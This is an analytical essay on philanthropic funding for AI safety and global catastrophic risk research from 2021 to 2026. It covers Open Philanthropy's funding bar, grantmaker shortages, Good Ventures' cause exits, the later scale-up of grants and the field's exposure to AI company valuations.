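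The number of applicants was growing anyway. Between late 2021 and early 2023, monthly applications to the LTFF rose by a factor of 2.6. If the fund had kept making the same number of grants each month, its acceptance rate would have fallen by 61%, more than twice the effect of a bar that excluded 28% of past grants. Applications had already doubled on average in 2022, and the Future Fund was open for most of that year. Skoglund and Jona cited very rough estimates that the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers grew from 20 at the end of 2016 to 300 by September 2022. The further rise in applications in early 2023 may have included people who had lost FTX money or fallen short of Open Philanthropy's new bar, but the LTFF's totals don't count them separately.

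The LTFF's separation from Open Philanthropy made its income less certain at a time when donations were low. Linch thought they were low partly because technology stocks and cryptocurrency had done poorly, and partly because FTX's collapse had left other organisations competing for the same donors. Open Philanthropy still gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, nearly half of what the fund granted that year, so the fund depended on Open Philanthropy about as much as before.

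Most of the LTFF's applicants had probably never applied to Open Philanthropy. One Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants overlapped with applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Open Philanthropy's bar could not have directly excluded people who never applied, but it could have hurt them by sending more people to compete for the LTFF's money.

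Open Philanthropy also had too few people to assess potential grants. Ajeya Cotra had begun making technical AI safety grants in November 2022, the month of the pause. In September 2023 she wrote that she was still the only person there who focused mainly on these grants, and that her first team member was due to start in October. She had spent her first few months working full-time on applicants affected by FTX's collapse, most of them academics. Since then, she had spent much of her time on existing grantees and projects referred by advisers.

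Cotra had avoided open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications, so an unknown researcher with a good technical project had few ways to reach her, regardless of the funding bar. She also set a higher standard for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's study or career change, because new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often ran into complications.

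This shortage began well before the bar rose. Longtermist grants had grown much faster than programme staff, and the average staff member handled over three and a half times as much money in 2022 as in 2019. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking, gave some of the reasons in Cotra, Hazell and colleagues' *AMA* (2023), a public question session on the forum. Open Philanthropy's first two alignment grantmakers had left for more direct work, and it was hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants. He had put off hiring for his own team for years because his strategy kept changing and he worried that new roles might disappear, but he now thought he should have started by 2021. He had since hired three people, but the team still constantly turned down opportunities for lack of time.

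Open Philanthropy (2023) acknowledged in a hiring notice that it had turned down potentially promising grants because it had no time to investigate them. Its programme officers expected that larger teams would make significantly more grants at or above the existing bar. If they were right, a lower bar would have done little for those projects, because nobody had checked whether they met the current one. But Open Philanthropy also said that its staff were seeing more opportunities in a field with less total funding, so it did not think the problem was only a lack of staff.

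That autumn Open Philanthropy was recruiting for more than 20 roles across its catastrophic risk teams, including three that Cotra added in *New roles on my team* (2023). Replying to a later post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of the funder's team leaders said that people hired early in their careers had moved large sums within 18 months, but that a team could take on only a limited number of them before it needed more experienced managers.

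## How the policy changed from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Berger reported that grantmaking on global catastrophic risks (GCR), the longtermist portfolio's new name, had not yet grown much since the pause. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had mainly expanded its staff. Its assets were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Berger announced that Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar while trying to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years. It did not want to do so by accepting weaker projects, "at least right now".

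### Why spending could double without lowering the bar

This plan came out of the review that Open Philanthropy had begun at the end of 2022 to advise Moskovitz and Tuna on how to divide their money between global health and GCR. Staff concluded that GCR should get more of any additional money, if they could find good enough projects.

Part of the reasoning was that GCR projects vary more in value than global health projects. Suppose ten global health projects all score between 10 and 12, and ten GCR projects score 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 100. With a bar of 9, a funder supports all the global health projects and the best five GCR projects. If its assets fall and the bar rises to 13, it drops every global health project but keeps the same five GCR projects. Real portfolios are less extreme, but a funder that has lost money should still cut more from the portfolio whose projects score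 close to the bar. Open Philanthropy had already announced that it would cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year.

FTX's collapse also strengthened the case for funding work on global catastrophic risks. It had more than doubled the value of an additional dollar in that area, according to Berger's rule of thumb that returns to funding are logarithmic. In global health, GiveWell had attracted other large donors, who had funded many of the best projects.

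The sudden public interest in AI was harder to interpret. AI risk was no longer short of attention, but Berger still saw little money for it from other philanthropists. The US, the UK and Japan had set up AI safety institutes, which made progress on policy look more achievable. Berger had also come to expect AI to have larger effects.

All this supports spending more on GCR. But under the logarithmic rule, the next dollar does k/F of good, where k reflects how much there is worth funding and F is the field's funding. If F doubles and k stays the same, the next dollar does half as much good, so the bar can stay the same only if k doubles too. Berger's estimate for growth in the supply of projects above the bar is 50% a year. If k and F both grow at that rate, spending doubles in about 1.7 years and the bar does not move. At 15% a year, doubling would take five years.

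If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would eventually have to lower the GCR bar or move money to another portfolio, and it had not decided which. It expected to revisit the division of funds before the end of 2026.

### The subjects Good Ventures stopped funding

Berger had also mentioned that Moskovitz and Tuna were becoming more involved, and that some decisions would now reflect their views. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not close any whole programme, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that working in so many areas took too much of its leaders' time and energy, and that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

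In its announcement, Good Ventures did not list the subjects it would stop funding. In the forum thread *An update from Good Ventures*, one reader named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, gene editing and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could matter morally). Good Ventures also stopped funding some other work related to AI.

Unlike the funding bar, these exits excluded work by subject, so Good Ventures would not fund a digital minds project however cost-effective it was. Open Philanthropy also raised its bar for recommending grants that would take up much of Good Ventures' limited time.

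Moskovitz wrote in the thread that money had come to feel unlimited and that "we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too". He wanted to give more of his attention to AI safety. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for the donors not valuing the work. Habryka also argued that people who aim to control AI systems ought to ask whether those systems have moral value.

The exits could affect grantees more than the 5% figure suggests. According to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, funding for the two animal subjects had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Another funder agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

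Good Ventures partly reversed the policy on 1 October 2025. It became open again to digital minds work and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants case by case.

### "Too slow" on technical safety

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called that rate "too slow" and wrote that the organisation was now "playing catchup".

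Berger gave two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people. Its search for an outside expert to lead the technical work failed, and Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took over in late 2024. Second, Open Philanthropy had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. He thought it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making this research more useful, because researchers could increasingly test predicted dangers on real systems.

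Berger did not name the higher bar as a cause. The bar could still have contributed through his second reason, because a funder that expects little from a kind of research will think fewer projects of that kind meet its bar.

Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. That suggests a lower bar alone would not have produced many more good grants. However, the team had avoided open calls because it lacked staff, which made it hard to know what it was missing.

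In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety proposals, aiming to give at least $40 million within a few months, nearly as much as it had committed to such research in all of 2024. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) described 21 research areas, marking the ones staff were especially eager to fund and others for which they would have a "high bar". Applicants still had no numerical threshold, but they now had some idea of how the bar varied by subject.

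Berger left open the larger question of whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because transformative AI seemed to be getting closer. He thought the answer depended heavily on whether staff could quickly find enough cost-effective uses for the money.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that by March 2026 Good Ventures was eager to accelerate its giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. In September 2026, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking published the totals for those areas in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

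| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

The AI column covers a wider range of work than the $50 million in spending that Berger had called too slow, which was only for technical research projects. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

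Open Philanthropy's largest AI safety grant ever was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Resolution later merged with Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that four people helped start in August 2023 by giving it $143,000 through Manifund's regranting programme. Manifund chose this success to help it raise money, so it is weak evidence about the average small grant, but it does show what a field can lose if nobody funds such projects in a lean year.

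Coefficient Giving also encouraged existing grantees to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, more than double its support over the previous four years.

Approvals became faster. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, whereas Cotra had described a process with as many as four layers of staff. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

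Coefficient Giving wanted to fund some work that nobody was available to do. In September 2026, it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving thought many suitable founders were working at the leading AI companies.

It gave two main reasons for the hurry. Its leaders increasingly expected transformative AI within a few years, which brought them closer to the critics who had called the 2023 spending plan too slow. They also expected many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years, and it leaves them better prepared to use later donations well.

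Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, applied similar reasoning to global health. Reid argued that if donors will soon compete to fund the same programmes, saving a life will cost more later, so Good Ventures should spend some of its money sooner. Jakob had made much the same case in 2022, when new donors were only a hope, but by 2026 Coefficient Giving was basing its plans on them.

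In 2024, Berger expected that a shortage of good GCR projects might force Open Philanthropy to lower the bar or move money elsewhere. Reid's announcement also changed that choice, because with Good Ventures giving more overall, both portfolios could grow at once.

### Whether the bar has fallen

Coefficient Giving published a lower bar for global health in 2026, but it did not say in its September post whether it had changed the bar for AI safety.

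Open Philanthropy's spending suggests that the bar may have fallen. The 2026 total is about six times the 2024 total. If the supply of good projects had kept growing by 50% a year, that supply would be only 2.25 times as large. Under the logarithmic rule, and if other funders' spending grew as fast as Open Philanthropy's, the next dollar in 2026 would do less than 40% as much good as in 2024.

Berger thought Open Philanthropy had spent too little on technical safety in 2024, so it probably left some good projects unfunded that year. Safety research may also be worth more if transformative AI is close. For either reason, spending could grow faster than the number of projects without a lower bar. The spending totals are therefore consistent with a lower bar or an unchanged one.

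What staff have said shows that a bar still exists. Coefficient Giving expected to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser was more explicit in a discussion below his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had asked how money could be sitting unspent when he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still have a funding gap for several reasons:

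- It might be looking for other donors so as not to depend on Coefficient Giving.
- It might have uses for the money that would do some good but fell below "our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI means return on investment).
- It might have found new uses for money soon after a grant, and staff could not reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It might be waiting for staff to assess a renewal or expansion.

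Only the second reason is about the bar. Muehlhauser did not say how high the bar was or which of Alexander's examples fell below it.

Alexander had also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if they did this well, Coefficient Giving could do the same. Muehlhauser answered that his new hires would spend most of their time developing strategy and finding founders for needed organisations that don't yet exist, which takes much longer than judging applications. That is a good reason to want experienced staff, but it does not fully answer Alexander, because giving more to a well-known organisation should take relatively little checking. Muehlhauser's last two reasons also suggest that some deserving grantees were waiting only because staff lacked time.

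Coefficient Giving said staff time was the main limit on how much it could do. It also could not easily hire from elsewhere, because there were only an estimated 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide (Hazell, 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, warned in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to reach projects.

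When staff time is scarcer than money, a grantmaker has to compare grants by how much good they do per hour of staff work. If a $25,000 grant and a $10 million grant each take 20 hours to investigate, the small one must do 400 times as much good per dollar to justify the same time. Small grants often take less time to investigate, but rarely 400 times less. An individual researcher could therefore find it as hard to get funding from Coefficient Giving as in 2023, even if its bar for good done per dollar had fallen.

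### What individual researchers can apply for

Some of Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals have been open to individuals. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due 25 January 2026, accepted independent applicants, but grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year. Muehlhauser later wrote that his team had closed a call for proposals to give staff more time to find founders. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which funds projects that help society prepare for transformative AI, was available in March 2026.

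Researchers who need less money can try several smaller funders. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimated that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million. Manifund made 234 grants worth $6 million, an average of about $26,000, and expected to give a similar total in 2026. It could approve a grant within days. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, planned about $4 million in fast grants for individuals and new projects.

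The LTFF still offered grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but it was in a transitional period and applicants might have to wait. The bulletin's rough estimate for the fund was $3 million, less than half of what the fund granted in 2023. Habryka had started Lightcone Commons, which expected to give $20 million in 2026 and planned four rounds a year. Moskovitz was among its first donors, so some of his money could reach small projects without taking up Coefficient Giving's staff time.

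### Dependence on AI company valuations

The field now relies less on one funder than it did in 2023. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety grants was about three-quarters in 2025 and would fall to a little over half in 2026, according to the bulletin's rough estimates, which count some money twice.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
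| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, some invested in companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |

But several of these funders could lose money at the same time. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. That projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had done so by late November.

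Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hurt the established donors as well as the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

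If a crash cut the field's expected funding by 80%, the logarithmic rule implies that the next dollar would do five times as much good, so the bar would have to rise about fivefold. After FTX, it had to rise somewhat more than twofold. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might be less serious than it sounds, because funding might be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. In that case, k in the formula would fall along with F, and the bar would rise by less. Leaving research unfunded would then do less harm to the world, but the researchers would still lose their salaries.

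In November 2026, Young wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022. The funder is spending partly in anticipation of other people's money, as it did before FTX collapsed. But this time much of the expected wealth is in companies with real products, and many of the largest grants come from Good Ventures, which already has the money. If there were a crash, Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, would have up to three years of funding while it adjusted. Organisations that expand because they expect donations from newly rich AI employees could have to make cuts almost immediately.
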